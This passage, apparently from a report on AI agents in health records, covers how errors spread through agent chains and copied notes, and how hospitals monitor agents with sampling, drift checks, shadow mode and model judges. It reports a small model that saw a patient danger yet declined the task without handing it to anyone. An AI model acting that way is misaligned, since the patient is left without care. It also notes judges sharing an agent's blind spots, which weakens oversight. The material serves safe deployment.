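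A patient's surprise at a screening invitation doesn't reliably reveal an error either. Because the transfer is automatic, some people with diabetes receive an invitation before their doctor has told them the diagnosis. When a patient says he isn't diabetic, screening staff can therefore explain it without suspecting an error, and under the guidance they advise him to consult his doctor.

Removing a patient involves more checks than adding one. If the practice marks the diabetes code as an error, he drops out of the next extract, but the screening service must then ask the practice whether it meant to remove him. This protects people with diabetes from losing their eye checks through a coding slip. If the practice instead saw his normal blood sugar and tried to correct the record by marking his diabetes as "in remission", he would stay on the list for life, because people in remission still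 need screening.

### Four agents in a chain

The London case shows that an error can spread, but a single case can't show how often that happens or where a check would catch the most errors. Singh and Pawar measured both in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports (*The Hallucination Snowball*, ICML workshop paper, 2026).

The first agent, the Researcher, extracted figures from company filings. The Analyst used those figures to calculate ratios and yearly changes. The Writer turned the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checked that the report was consistent. Each later agent received only the previous agent's text, so the Reviewer could not consult the filings.

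Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output, across 140 questions. They changed sums of money and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. After each stage, they checked for the errors in two ways. The language model GPT-4o acted as a judge, looking for suspicious claims without access to the correct answers, and an ordinary program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

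| Text examined | Errors found by the judge | Errors found by matching numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Detection fell because the errors changed form. In the paper's example, the Researcher's output lists Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from that figure, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves a coherent paragraph. Anyone with the filing could have checked the original number in seconds, but checking the final paragraph means tracing the explanation back to the calculation and then to the number.

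Something similar could happen with the letter from the heart clinic. If the agent misreads a potassium of 6.9 as 4.9, comparing its entry with the letter will reveal the mistake. But once a later step changes 4.9 to "potassium normal", and another changes that to "heart clinic review, no action needed", the entry no longer contains a number to check against the letter.

### Checking at each handover

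In a further experiment, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report when there were no checks, and 58.4% survived when a number-matching check ran after the last agent. When the same check ran at each of the three handovers and corrections were passed to the next agent, only 16.2% survived.

The large difference overstates the importance of timing, because the check at the end could flag an error but no agent came after it to make the correction. In the earlier experiment, number matching still found 67.1% of the errors in the finished report, so a final check that could hold back a report would probably have done much better than the 58.4% result. A check after an agent's last step is useful if it runs before the agent writes to the patient record.

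Singh and Pawar also give a formula for the chance that an error survives a chain of *n* agents:

P(survival) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ₋₁

Here *s*ₖ is the share of errors that pass the check at handover *k*. The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors, so the shares that passed were 0.246, 0.483 and 0.893. Multiplying these shares gives a prediction that about 10.6% of errors will survive all three checks, but the measured figure was 16.2%.

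The paper attributes the gap to numbers that changed format, for instance through rounding or a change of units, so that the check failed to match them. The formula is also doubtful because multiplying the shares assumes that an error which passes one check is no harder than average for the next one to catch. But all three checks used the same method and mostly caught the same errors. The first caught 75.4%, and all three together caught 76.9%. So 23.1% of errors passed every check, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Survival was lower than 23.1% because some errors disappeared without any check, for instance when a later agent left the number out. In the unchecked chain, nearly 40% of errors disappeared without a check.

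A hospital therefore gains little by repeating the same kind of check. A second check of a different kind is more likely to catch errors that the first missed. For example, one check could compare numbers with the letter, and the other could look for the diagnosis in the patient's earlier results.

The exact rates should not be applied to health records. The experiment used financial documents, where a right answer is a number that a program can match, and a chain with no branches or loops. The planted errors were fairly large, and the paper did not test shifts below 5%. Number matching would not detect a change of meaning, such as "tonsillitis" turning into "angina". The experiment also did not test chains that pass on typed fields instead of prose. A FHIR record that keeps the potassium value in its own field, with its unit and date, might avoid much of the loss.

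### Copied notes and problem lists

Errors were spreading through patient records long before language models, because clinicians write notes by copying earlier ones and updating them. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit at an American teaching hospital. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes written by residents (doctors in training) rose from 42% to 56%.

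One reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes written by residents against test results, drug charts and orders. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Others came from outdated text. One note contained "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-ray studies in the past 24 hours. In 46% of the notes, some of the text came from another author.

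These figures come from one unit and one reviewer, and the study did not assess whether the errors harmed anyone. Copying did not necessarily cause every error found in copied text, and only out-of-date statements became more common as the copied share rose. An agent reading such notes will still find the same statement repeatedly, each time with a new date and sometimes with a new author. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, found that they could remove 47.3% of the text in the records of 1,000 Stanford patients as template wording or repetition.

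AI might spread text that people have copied, but it might also reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that, in a network of emergency departments, notes drafted by software that listens to consultations contained less copied-forward text. The study did not check whether the new text was accurate.

Errors in a problem list, the part of the record that sets out a patient's current conditions, reach software more directly because many programs use the list to decide which warnings and reminders to show. *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care* (Nair, Bekker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 studies and reported that these lists typically omit 30–50% of relevant chronic conditions. Some entries are outdated or duplicated, and it is often unclear who should maintain the list. One of the studies, in children's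 trauma care, found that staff mostly added items and seldom marked them as resolved or deleted them.

A false diagnosis may stay on the problem list for years. Omissions spread too. If the practice group's agent fails to add kidney disease, the prescribing software won't warn about drugs that damage the kidneys. An agent that later reads the list may then take the missing entry as evidence that the patient doesn't have kidney disease.

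### Registries and insurers

Practices often send out data without the accompanying explanation. A screening service or disease registry receives a code and a date, but may not receive the letter that would show the code is wrong. Insurers receive diagnoses on payment claims, and those claims become another record of the patient's health.

Direct measurements of AI errors that reach these outside copies are hard to find, but researchers have measured how well the copies agree with the records. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* compared one Florida health system's records with claims to Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, for patients with type 2 diabetes between 2013 and 2020. Agreement averaged about 96% for heart failure, 78% for stroke and 50% for heart attack. The study wasn't about AI, and its figures don't show which source was right.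 But they suggest that comparing a record with claims would be a poor way to find an agent's mistakes, because the two already disagree so often for some conditions.

### When an agent reads its own output

In a self-confirming record, several entries appear to support each other but all derive from the same mistake. Suppose the practice group's agent wrongly codes a man as diabetic on Monday. On Tuesday it writes a referral letter that mentions his diabetes, and the hospital's reply a week later repeats it as part of his history. The agent then finds a diabetes code in the record and a hospital letter that appears to confirm it.

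Suppose that 1% of men like him have diabetes, and that a mention of diabetes is 20 times as likely in the record of a man who has it as in the record of one who doesn't. After one mention, the chance that he has diabetes is about 17%. After two independent mentions it is 80%, and after three it is 99%. But if the second and third mentions derive from the first, they add no evidence, and the chance is still 17%. An agent that counts them separately will assign a 99% probability to a diagnosis based on one misread letter.

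In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens when one language model reads text that another has added to a record. They used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public set of real intensive care records that predate such models. One model added a diagnosis that was not in the record, worded as unconfirmed with phrases such as "possible" or "not excluded". A second model then summarised the stay.

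The added diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across five other models that read the records, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Summaries that repeated the diagnosis nearly always described it as possible rather than confirmed. The standard measures of summary quality barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would have missed the error.

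The second model was, in a sense, following its instructions, which were to keep possible findings as possible. Nothing available to it showed that this one lacked support. The two models whose summaries were rated most accurate also passed on the most added diagnoses. This may be because models that summarize more accurately are also more thorough in carrying over whatever the record contains.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is small, but it suggests that an unsupported diagnosis can affect care even if it never becomes "confirmed".

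In another part of the study, the researchers inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the record. Later summaries were somewhat worse than when the record contained the same amount of copied human text. When inserted text made up half of the record, accuracy ratings were 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with random snippets of copied human text. This effect was modest, about half the ordinary variation between runs. Having a model reword human notes without changing their content made almost no difference, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries rather than from machine wording.

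Reading its own summaries didn't help one of the models, which did about as badly as a model that read someone else's. The study covered only one round of writing and reading, so it can't show whether the effects would grow over the hundreds of rounds that an agent on patient records could go through.

### Documents that an agent keeps rewriting

Some agents maintain a running summary of each patient and rewrite it when a new letter arrives. Each rewrite can damage facts that the new letter doesn't mention. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage in 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation.

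Their test used reversible edits. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merge them back in date order. If it made no mistakes, the result would match the original. The researchers ran ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and compared the final document with the first. The three best of 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average.

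After two edits, the documents from those three models still scored between 94% and 97%, so short tests gave little warning of the later damage. About 80% of that damage came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, rather than from gradual decline. In the stronger models, most of the damage was content that was present but wrong. Such errors are harder to notice in a patient's summary than a missing paragraph, because a wrong dose looks as complete as a right one.

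Longer documents scored lower. After 20 edits by GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) scored 91.4%, compared with 59.9% for documents of 10,000 tokens. Giving four models basic tools for reading files and running code lowered their scores by a further six points on average, though a better-designed agent might have done better with those tools.

The test used no patient records, and few practices would ask for such drastic restructuring 20 times in a row. Newer models have also appeared since then. The practice group can avoid much of the risk by having its agent add a dated entry for each letter and leave earlier entries unchanged. If staff want a summary, the agent can write a new one from the original documents, though rereading them each time raises the bill for the model.

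### Safeguards and their costs

A source link connects a code or statement to the document, and ideally the passage, that it came from. With such links, an agent that found diabetes in three places in a record could trace all three to one letter. A reviewer could open the letter and see that it was about tonsillitis.

Hospitals have some of the data needed to trace copied text. Databases behind the widely used Epic record system store which earlier notes and templates an author drew on, and many hospitals have logged such information since at least 2012. But the database that Cahoon and colleagues used does not mark which words came from where, so they inferred this by matching text. Their method found 86% of the template wording that reviewers had marked by hand. They did not measure how well it found copied passages, because they had no reliable standard for comparison. Grattan and colleagues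 note that Epic's tracking may attribute a passage to someone who copied it instead of the person who first wrote it.

Providers charge by the amount of text a model processes, so removing repeated text from notes could save money. Cahoon and colleagues project net savings of $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three years at a large hospital, depending on the model's price. Information extraction worked about as well on the shortened notes. But their method keeps the first copy of a repeated passage, so a false statement would stay in the record, though without the repetition that made it look well supported.

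Checks at handover take little time when a program can do them. The three number checks in the financial chain added about 0.9 seconds per report. At that rate, checking the practice group's 1,000 documents a day would take 15 minutes of computing time. Only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct number.

More seriously, in 87 of the 266 cases the check removed the wrong number but the next agent failed to put in the right one. The financial reports were also rated less internally consistent, at 3.93 out of 5 against 4.44 with a check only at the end, although the evaluator didn't have the true figures and so couldn't reward accuracy. In a clinical letter, a missing drug dose could be dangerous. When an item in a clinical document fails a check, the agent should go back to the source or leave the item for a person. Singh and Pawar also advise checking anything before it enters an agent's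 memory, because every later run may read it.

Human checks take much more time. *Automated Diagnosis Alerts to Enhance Problem List Completeness* (Shrestha, Del Vecchio and colleagues, 2025) studied automatic prompts to add diagnoses to problem lists at two hospitals. Clinicians accepted 9.87% of the 20,577 prompts they received over six months. Even at ten seconds each, the roughly 18,500 prompts they didn't accept would have taken about 50 hours. Busy clinicians may dismiss correct suggestions too, so the low rate doesn't show that the suggestions were wrong. But it does suggest that if a practice asks doctors to confirm every new code, they will soon start clicking without reading.

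Labels on machine-written text are the simplest safeguard to add. In the London case, the words "generated by Annie AI" helped the patient trace the source of his diagnosis, but only after the invitation had arrived. A screening service that receives only the diagnosis code won't see a label on the summary. To be useful there, the label would have to be sent with the code, and the receiving software would have to act on it.

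It is less obvious how an agent should treat text labelled as machine-written. The agent could use such text to find documents, but need an original source before it adds a diagnosis or closes an item. This is more workable than ignoring all machine-written text, which would lose correct information, including the agent's own reminder that a repeat potassium test is outstanding. *From Sentiment to Signal*, which concerns software that analyses the language of intensive care notes, proposes something similar for copied text. It suggests giving heavily duplicated notes less weight or having the software decline to give a result, and reporting how often it declines. In the practice group, staff would have another document to read each time the agent declined.

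## How failures are noticed while the agent keeps running

Checks at handover stop some errors before they reach the record. Others will get through, and somebody has to find them while the agent carries on working. Monitoring is the repeated measurement of a system in use, by someone whose job is to compare the results with what they should be. For an agent worker, it has to answer four separate questions:

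- Is the agent running?
- Is it receiving all its input?
- Is its output right?
- Are patients better or worse off?

A silent failure passes the first of these. If the practice group's scanner delivered blank pages on a Sunday, each signal would respond differently.

| Question | Signals | What happens on the Sunday of the blank pages |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent running? | Heartbeats, queue age, completion rate | All look normal |
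| Is it receiving all its input? | Counts matched between source and destination, amount of text per document | Counts match, but the amount of text falls to almost nothing |
| Is its output right? | Sampled review, staff edits and rejections | A reviewer opens a blank document on Monday |
| Are patients better or worse off? | Time to treatment, later hospital admissions | Some patients get treatment late, and the figures show it weeks afterwards |

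A heartbeat is a short signal that a program sends at fixed intervals, so a missing signal reveals a crash. Queue age is how long the oldest unprocessed document has been waiting, and a high queue age reveals an agent that is running but stuck. Neither measure detects blank pages, which take less time to process than real letters and would probably make the queue shorter than usual.

Completion rates also don't measure whether the agent's work is correct. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical agent that listens to consultations and turns them into entries in the patient's chart. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note ran into at least one error, typically because the model's output had the wrong format. Automatic retries fixed most of these, and 99.6% of attempts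 ended in a finished note. But retries don't correct a note that has the right format and the wrong content, and in four of the seven versions tested, the median note scored only about 84% against criteria that clinicians had written.

The group can check whether the agent receives everything by comparing counts at both ends. If the laboratory sent 412 results and the agent logged 409, three are missing. The group has to compare each source separately, because three missing results would go unnoticed in the ordinary variation of a 1,000-document day. It also has to check content, since a blank page counts as a document. At Stanford, ChatEHR's automations log the response time, the amount of text processed and any error codes for every request. All calls to language models pass through one gateway, which Stanford HAI says puts logging and monitoring for every model provider in one place. With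 an alert set for it, a sudden fall in text per document would show up there within the hour.

The remaining two questions take longer to answer. A person usually has to read the output to tell whether it is right. Patients' outcomes matter most, but they become known late and have many causes. For example, a woman with dangerously high potassium may end up in hospital even if her doctor acts on the letter the same day.

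### What a daily sample finds

If the practice group's agent has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, it escalates 19 of the day's 20 urgent documents and 49 of the other 980. It automatically files the remaining 932, one of which is urgent. Staff can't read them all, but at two minutes each they could check 50 in an hour and 40 minutes.

If reviewers pick the 50 at random, the sample has a 5.4% chance (50 in 932) of containing the day's missed document. They will find a miss about every 19 days, by which time the agent will have missed about 19 urgent documents. If misses double to two a day, they will find one about every nine days. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every miss they see.

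The difference between 19 days and nine can be hard to notice because staff find misses at irregular intervals. When misses occur at their usual rate, staff have about a 20% chance of finding none in a 30-day month and about a 22% chance of finding three or more. Three finds in a month might therefore mean that the agent has got worse, or that reviewers found more misses by chance.

### When to raise an alarm

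A control limit is a value that a measurement should rarely cross if nothing has changed. For example, the practice group might investigate whenever a month's checks find a certain number of misses. With a lower limit, the group would notice a real change sooner but get more false alarms.

| Investigate if a month's checks find | False alarms while misses stay at one a day | Average time to an alarm after misses double |
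|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | About every 5 months | 1.6 months |
| 4 or more misses | About once a year | 2.5 months |
| 5 or more misses | About every 3½ years | 4.5 months |

With the middle limit, the agent would miss about 75 more urgent documents than usual before the alarm went off. The group can shorten this delay by accepting more false alarms, but staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking the real ones seriously. To shorten the delay without more false alarms, the group has to check more documents or get better at choosing which ones to check.

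Large faults show up sooner in figures that software can count every day. The agent escalates an average of 68 documents a day. If that number varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about eight, and limits set three standard deviations either side run from 43 to 93. Even if the agent hadn't changed, the count would fall outside those limits about once a year, or about every three weeks if the limits were two standard deviations. The volume of post also varies by day of the week, so the group would have to compare each day with the same day in other weeks.

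A scanner that delivers only blank pages would push escalations below 43 on the first day. A doubling of misses would lower the average number of escalations from 68 to 67, which nobody would notice. So the group can detect a breakdown by counting escalations, but it has to read documents to detect a gradual loss of sensitivity.

### Choosing which documents to check

Reviewers find more misses if they focus on the documents where misses are more likely. A simple rule could flag 100 of the 932 auto-filed documents as risky because they mention a changed drug or an abnormal result, or because they are poorly scanned. If those 100 contain 60% of the misses, and staff check 40 of them plus ten of the other 832, they will find a miss about every four days instead of every 19, without reading more.

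The ten checks on documents not classed as risky will find a miss only about once in seven months. They are still worth making, because without them the group would never learn that its rule overlooks a type of urgent letter. To estimate the total number of misses, the group has to weight the ones it finds. It checks two in five of the risky documents, so each miss found there counts as 2.5 misses. Each miss found among the rest counts as about 83, so a single one raises the estimate sharply.

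Staff can also find misses through later events. A program could recheck a patient's auto-filed documents whenever the patient has an emergency admission, the same clinic writes again, or the laboratory telephones about a result. If one missed document in three led to such an event within two weeks, this search would find a miss about every three days. By then the patient has already waited and may have been harmed. The search also overlooks any miss that has no visible consequence.

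### What staff reactions reveal

Staff comment on, correct and reject an agent's output as they work with it, which takes less work than a separate review. But they see only what the agent passes to them. The practice group's staff receive 68 documents a day, of which 49 (72%) turn out not to be urgent. If the agent filed twice as many urgent letters without passing them on, staff would receive 67 documents, of which 73% would not be urgent, so their rejection rate would barely change.

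Stanford's clinician agreement rates for ChatEHR also don't measure how many suitable patients the automations missed. Shah and colleagues divide the monitoring of ChatEHR into system integrity (whether jobs run without errors), performance (whether the output is accurate) and impact (whether it brings the intended benefit). The automations had few errors in more than 7,500 runs. To measure performance, Stanford asks clinicians whether they agree with a flag. They agreed with 81% of flags from the hospice automation and 77.9% of flags from the surgical one. The target for the tool that flags infections after surgery is only 10% agreement, because it is meant to flag broadly. The transfer automation has no performance figure because it went live before Stanford collected feedback consistently.

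*Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine*, the hospital's account in *Nature Medicine*, concludes that monitoring the chat window requires new methods. Stanford sorts logged questions by type of task, collects users' ratings for each type, and measures errors directly in the most common task, writing summaries.

Users approved of 72.6% of the patient history summaries they rated, but a separate analysis of 719 summaries from autumn 2025 estimated an average of 2.33 unsupported claims in each, close to the July pilot's estimate of 2.49. Of the 2.33, 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it, for example by giving a different laboratory value. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so most of the errors were in the other half. A busy doctor may reasonably approve of a summary that helps with the question at hand without noticing a wrong date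 further down.

Users rarely leave ratings. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings on 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%, with an assistant built into the record system of an academic medical centre. Residents used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more often. The average rating therefore over-represents some jobs and departments.

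Even sparse ratings can help a hospital decide where to look for failures. Unell and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, before the assistant answered, whether the user would reject the answer. Over 19 weeks, the model gave a randomly chosen rejected query a higher risk than a randomly chosen accepted one 71.9% of the time. Using only the text of the query, it did so 61.8% of the time. The improvement came from adding the user's profession and department and which language model would answer.

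When the researchers also asked GPT-4.1 to make the same prediction, it was right at most 55% of the time, whereas always predicting acceptance would have been right 61% of the time. A hospital could run extra checks on queries with a high predicted risk of rejection. But the prediction is about what users dislike, and they sometimes reject a correct answer because of its style.

Most of the evidence on impact is about workload. According to the website of Stanford's Shah Lab, referral triage at the hospital's contact centre took 17.7% less time with ChatEHR, and the backlog fell from five days to two. A shorter backlog should mean that urgent referrals wait less, but it could also shrink while the tool ranks more of them too low. A hospital therefore needs to track how long urgent cases wait as well as the length of the queue.

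### Drift

Drift can make the error rates measured at launch out of date. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right response to the same input changes. Data drift occurs, for example, when a laboratory redesigns its reports. An example of concept drift is a new guideline that lowers the potassium level at which a patient needs treatment the same day, after which the agent may handle a letter exactly as it did last year and be wrong.

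Zhou adds that a new model version or an edited prompt can change a system's behaviour even if nobody has changed the surrounding product code. Some of these changes happen on a known date, which makes them easier to test for.

Stanford reruns each automation's test cases whenever a provider updates or withdraws the underlying model. The practice group could do the same with 200 past letters known to be urgent. The agent would miss about ten at 95% sensitivity and about 20 at 90%, so a single run would usually reveal a drop of this size, which might take months to show in the daily random sample. The replay detects the drop sooner because every letter in it is urgent, compared with one in 932 of the auto-filed documents.

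Testing an agent on a fixed set of old letters can't show that new letters look different. Stanford's other checks help to tell the causes apart. If the agent's results on the stored cases get worse, the model or the prompt has probably changed. If staff extract the same patients' data again and it no longer matches the stored copy, the fault lies in the data retrieval or in the way clinicians document. If neither test shows a change but errors rise in new cases, the patients, the letters or the clinical standards have probably changed. Stanford adds clinicians' verdicts on recent cases to its test sets, which keeps them closer to current work. When guidelines change, someone also has to correct the old answers in those sets.

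A weakness in the model may affect many tasks slightly. If a new version is worse at reading negative statements, the errors will be spread over letters, test results and referrals, and there may be too few in any one of them to notice. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring based on capabilities in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*. The practice group could do this by counting misread negatives across all document types together.

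### Trying out a new version

Canvas Medical's work on Hyperscribe is a detailed example of testing changes before release. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing 1,646 sets of scoring criteria for 823 cases, most of them from real consultations. Testing each new version then cost about $3,600 in computing. The company compared seven versions and scored about 57,000 notes.

The median score was 84.0% for the original version and stayed between 83% and 84% through three rounds of changes to prompts, data formats and how the agent detected instructions. It rose to 94.7% in the version that switched to newer language models. The last two versions cut costs and scored about the same. The weakest quarter of notes also improved but still scored about 80% or less. Changing the model raised scores more than months of engineering had, but a future model update could also lower them.

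Clinicians using Hyperscribe left 107 comments over three months, and the share reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. After one clinician complained that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own, for example, the engineers rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and changed the speech recognition software.

These results warrant caution because the study had no comparison group and its first four authors work for Canvas. Clinicians who grow used to a fault may stop reporting it, so a falling share of complaints is weak evidence of fewer errors. The clinicians in the study found treatment plans especially hard to turn into criteria, so the scores may be least informative about the part of a note where a mistake could do most harm. Neither the scores nor the comments measure what happened to patients.

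Shadow mode tests a new version on today's documents without risk to patients, because nobody sees or acts on its output. In the practice group, the new version could process every document alongside the old one. If the two disagreed on 3% of documents, or 30 a day, staff could read those in an hour. Some would be urgent letters that the old version had just missed, so the trial would also help staff monitor the agent in use. In two weeks, the new version would process about 280 urgent documents.

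The comparison cannot detect letters that both versions get wrong. Shadow mode also does not show how staff will respond to the output, for instance whether they will trust it too readily. If the benchmark is what staff decided, their oversights will count as correct answers, as they could in Stanford's surgical screening.

In a staged release, a new version takes over a small part of the work and then gradually more. Stanford opened ChatEHR's chat window to 15 users in January 2025 and to about 150 by June, before offering it to some 7,000 clinicians in September. Hospitals can also use small trials to stop a bad idea early. When Stanford tried drafts of nurses' shift summaries in 2024, only an eighth were usable.

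A small release gives little evidence about rare errors, though. If the practice group's new version handles 5% of the post, it will receive one urgent document a day. If it misses twice as many of these as the old version, it will miss one every ten days instead of one every 20. The small release limits the harm, but the group would need months to see the difference. It makes sense to measure sensitivity by replay and in shadow mode, and to use the staged release to find faults that appear only when output takes effect, such as duplicate tasks in a doctor's inbox.

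### Language models as judges

A language model could read all 932 auto-filed documents and pick out the doubtful ones. If it caught 80% of misses and wrongly flagged 5% of the correctly filed documents, it would pass about 47 a day to staff. Staff would find a miss on four days out of five, while reading slightly fewer documents than in the random sample of 50.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. In those that compared model judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. Judges also have known biases and may favour longer answers, the first of two answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or the output of related models. Researchers can reduce these biases by shuffling the order of answers, hiding which model wrote each one, and combining several judgments.

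Raw agreement can mislead in the same way as an overall success rate. A judge that approved every auto-filed document would agree with a perfect clinician on 99.9% of them without ever finding a miss. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party approves a document. For the judge that approves everything, the two are equal, so kappa is zero.

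Li and colleagues warn that a judge may share failure modes with the model it evaluates. In the practice group, that could hide a deterioration. For example, if the agent and the judge run on the same model, an update could make both ignore handwritten notes in the margins of letters. If the agent's misses then doubled from one a day to two and the judge caught none of the new ones, it would still find 0.8 a day, so the chart that staff watch would stay flat. The misses that nobody finds would rise from 0.2 a day to 1.2.

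A judge that uses another company's model and reads the original scan instead of the agent's text would probably share fewer of the agent's blind spots. It might still share some, since different models can fail on the same letters. The group would therefore still need people to read a small random sample of documents, including ones the judge has approved. If reviewers find misses there more often than expected from the judge's record, the judge needs retesting.

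### Patients who notice

Patients know what happened to them, so they find errors that professionals have overlooked. In August 2026, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned about mistakes by AI scribes, tools that listen to consultations and write the notes and letters. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026), following a report in the Guardian, describes a patient who read in their notes that they had demyelination, a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe had left out "null". Another scribe replaced a drug's name with a similar one. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

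Healthwatch England began looking into AI scribes because patients had complained to its local branches about errors in their records, according to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026). The complaints show that patients can catch such errors, but not how common the errors are. Health services in England use 27 scribes, and nobody has published a count of the notes that patients read and found correct. Patients also find plenty of errors that don't involve AI. In an earlier Healthwatch survey, covered in Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*, people reported wrong personal details and missing diagnoses, treatments and drugs.

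Patients can look for an AI scribe's mistakes only if they know it was used, and staff do not have to ask them to opt in. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes one patient who had "no idea it was even being used". Healthwatch England proposes telling patients about the scribe and giving them the notes to check.

Patients have less chance to notice mistakes by an agent that files letters, because filing normally produces nothing for them to read. The practice group could send each patient a short message about which letter has arrived and what the practice intends to do. A woman whose heart clinic has told her to stop a tablet would have reason to telephone if the practice told her "no action needed". Some patients won't read the message, and others will be too ill to respond, so the group could not treat silence as confirmation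 that the letter was handled correctly.

### From the fault to the people affected

It takes time for anyone to notice a failure, and the people responsible for the affected system may hear about it even later. Both delays occurred in a 2026 incident involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed in June, OpenAI knew of it in August, and the government received a report in September.

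Better monitoring would shorten only the first delay. To shorten the second, an organisation has to decide in advance who must be told about a fault, and how soon. If the practice group's agent missed two urgent letters a day, and patients were first warned three months after the fault began, about 180 would have gone unanswered by then.

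## When an agent should hand a case to staff

Staff who monitor an agent can estimate how many urgent documents it misses. They can lower that number by making it escalate more readily, but every extra escalation takes staff time.

An agent can deal with a doubtful case in three ways that may look as careful as escalating it but don't give the case to anyone else.

| What the agent does | Example in the practice group | Who has the case afterwards |
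|---|---|---|
| Asks for a missing fact | The letter gives no dose, so the agent writes to the clinic | The agent, which waits for a reply |
| Declines | The scan is illegible, so the agent stops work on it | Nobody |
| Raises an alert | A warning appears when someone next opens the record | Nobody, unless that person decides to act |
| Escalates | The duty doctor gets a task that needs a response today | The duty doctor, once she accepts it |

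An agent can detect a danger and still fail to hand the case to staff. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, a fictional request for a potassium supplement. The patient's morning result was low, at 3.1, but a newer one was high, at 5.9, with a note that blood cells in the sample might have burst, which can falsely raise the reading. The model correctly identified the danger in its explanation but declined the task, with a stated confidence of 95%, so in a real practice nobody would have received the case.

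### The threshold for a handover

An agent should escalate when the expected harm of a miss is greater than the expected cost of an unnecessary handover. If *p* is the probability that a case needs a person, *M* the cost of a missed escalation and *U* the cost of an unnecessary one, the agent should escalate when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *U*

Rearranged, this gives a threshold for *p*:

*p* > *U* / (*M* + *U*)

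If a miss is five times as bad as an unnecessary handover, the threshold for handing over a document is a 1/6 chance, or about 17%, that it is urgent. Of six documents at that threshold, one on average is urgent. Filing all six would result in one miss, and escalating all six would result in five unnecessary handovers, which is equally bad.

Zheng and colleagues chose the 5:1 ratio before they ran their experiment. They also awarded a point for each correct decision, so a mistake lost that point as well as incurring the penalty, which makes the effective ratio 6:2 and raises the threshold to 1/4. They don't claim that 5:1 reflects clinical harm or staffing costs, and it would be far too low for the practice group. If an unnecessary handover takes three minutes of a doctor's time, then under a 5:1 ratio a missed letter about dangerous potassium counts the same as 15 wasted minutes.

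The threshold falls to about 5% at 20:1 and about 1% at 100:1. In the practice group, 2% of documents are urgent, so at any ratio above 49:1 the agent should escalate a document unless it has evidence that the document is less likely than average to be urgent. The group can set different ratios for different documents, since missing a change of address usually does less harm than missing a potassium result.

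The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the agent gives each document in a group a 1% chance of being urgent, but 5% of them turn out to be urgent, it will hand none of them to staff under a 2% threshold.

### Small models that answer when they should escalate

Zheng and colleagues wrote 40 short scenarios to test whether models choose the right action. The scenarios covered updating notes, answering questions from supplied evidence, replying to patients and routing calls to a nurse line. Each had two wordings and five versions:

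- clean, with complete and clear information
- missing, without a crucial fact
- stale, with an outdated summary placed after newer information
- conflicting, with sources that disagree or a patient who plays down worrying findings
- late risk, with a danger sign that arrives after the request

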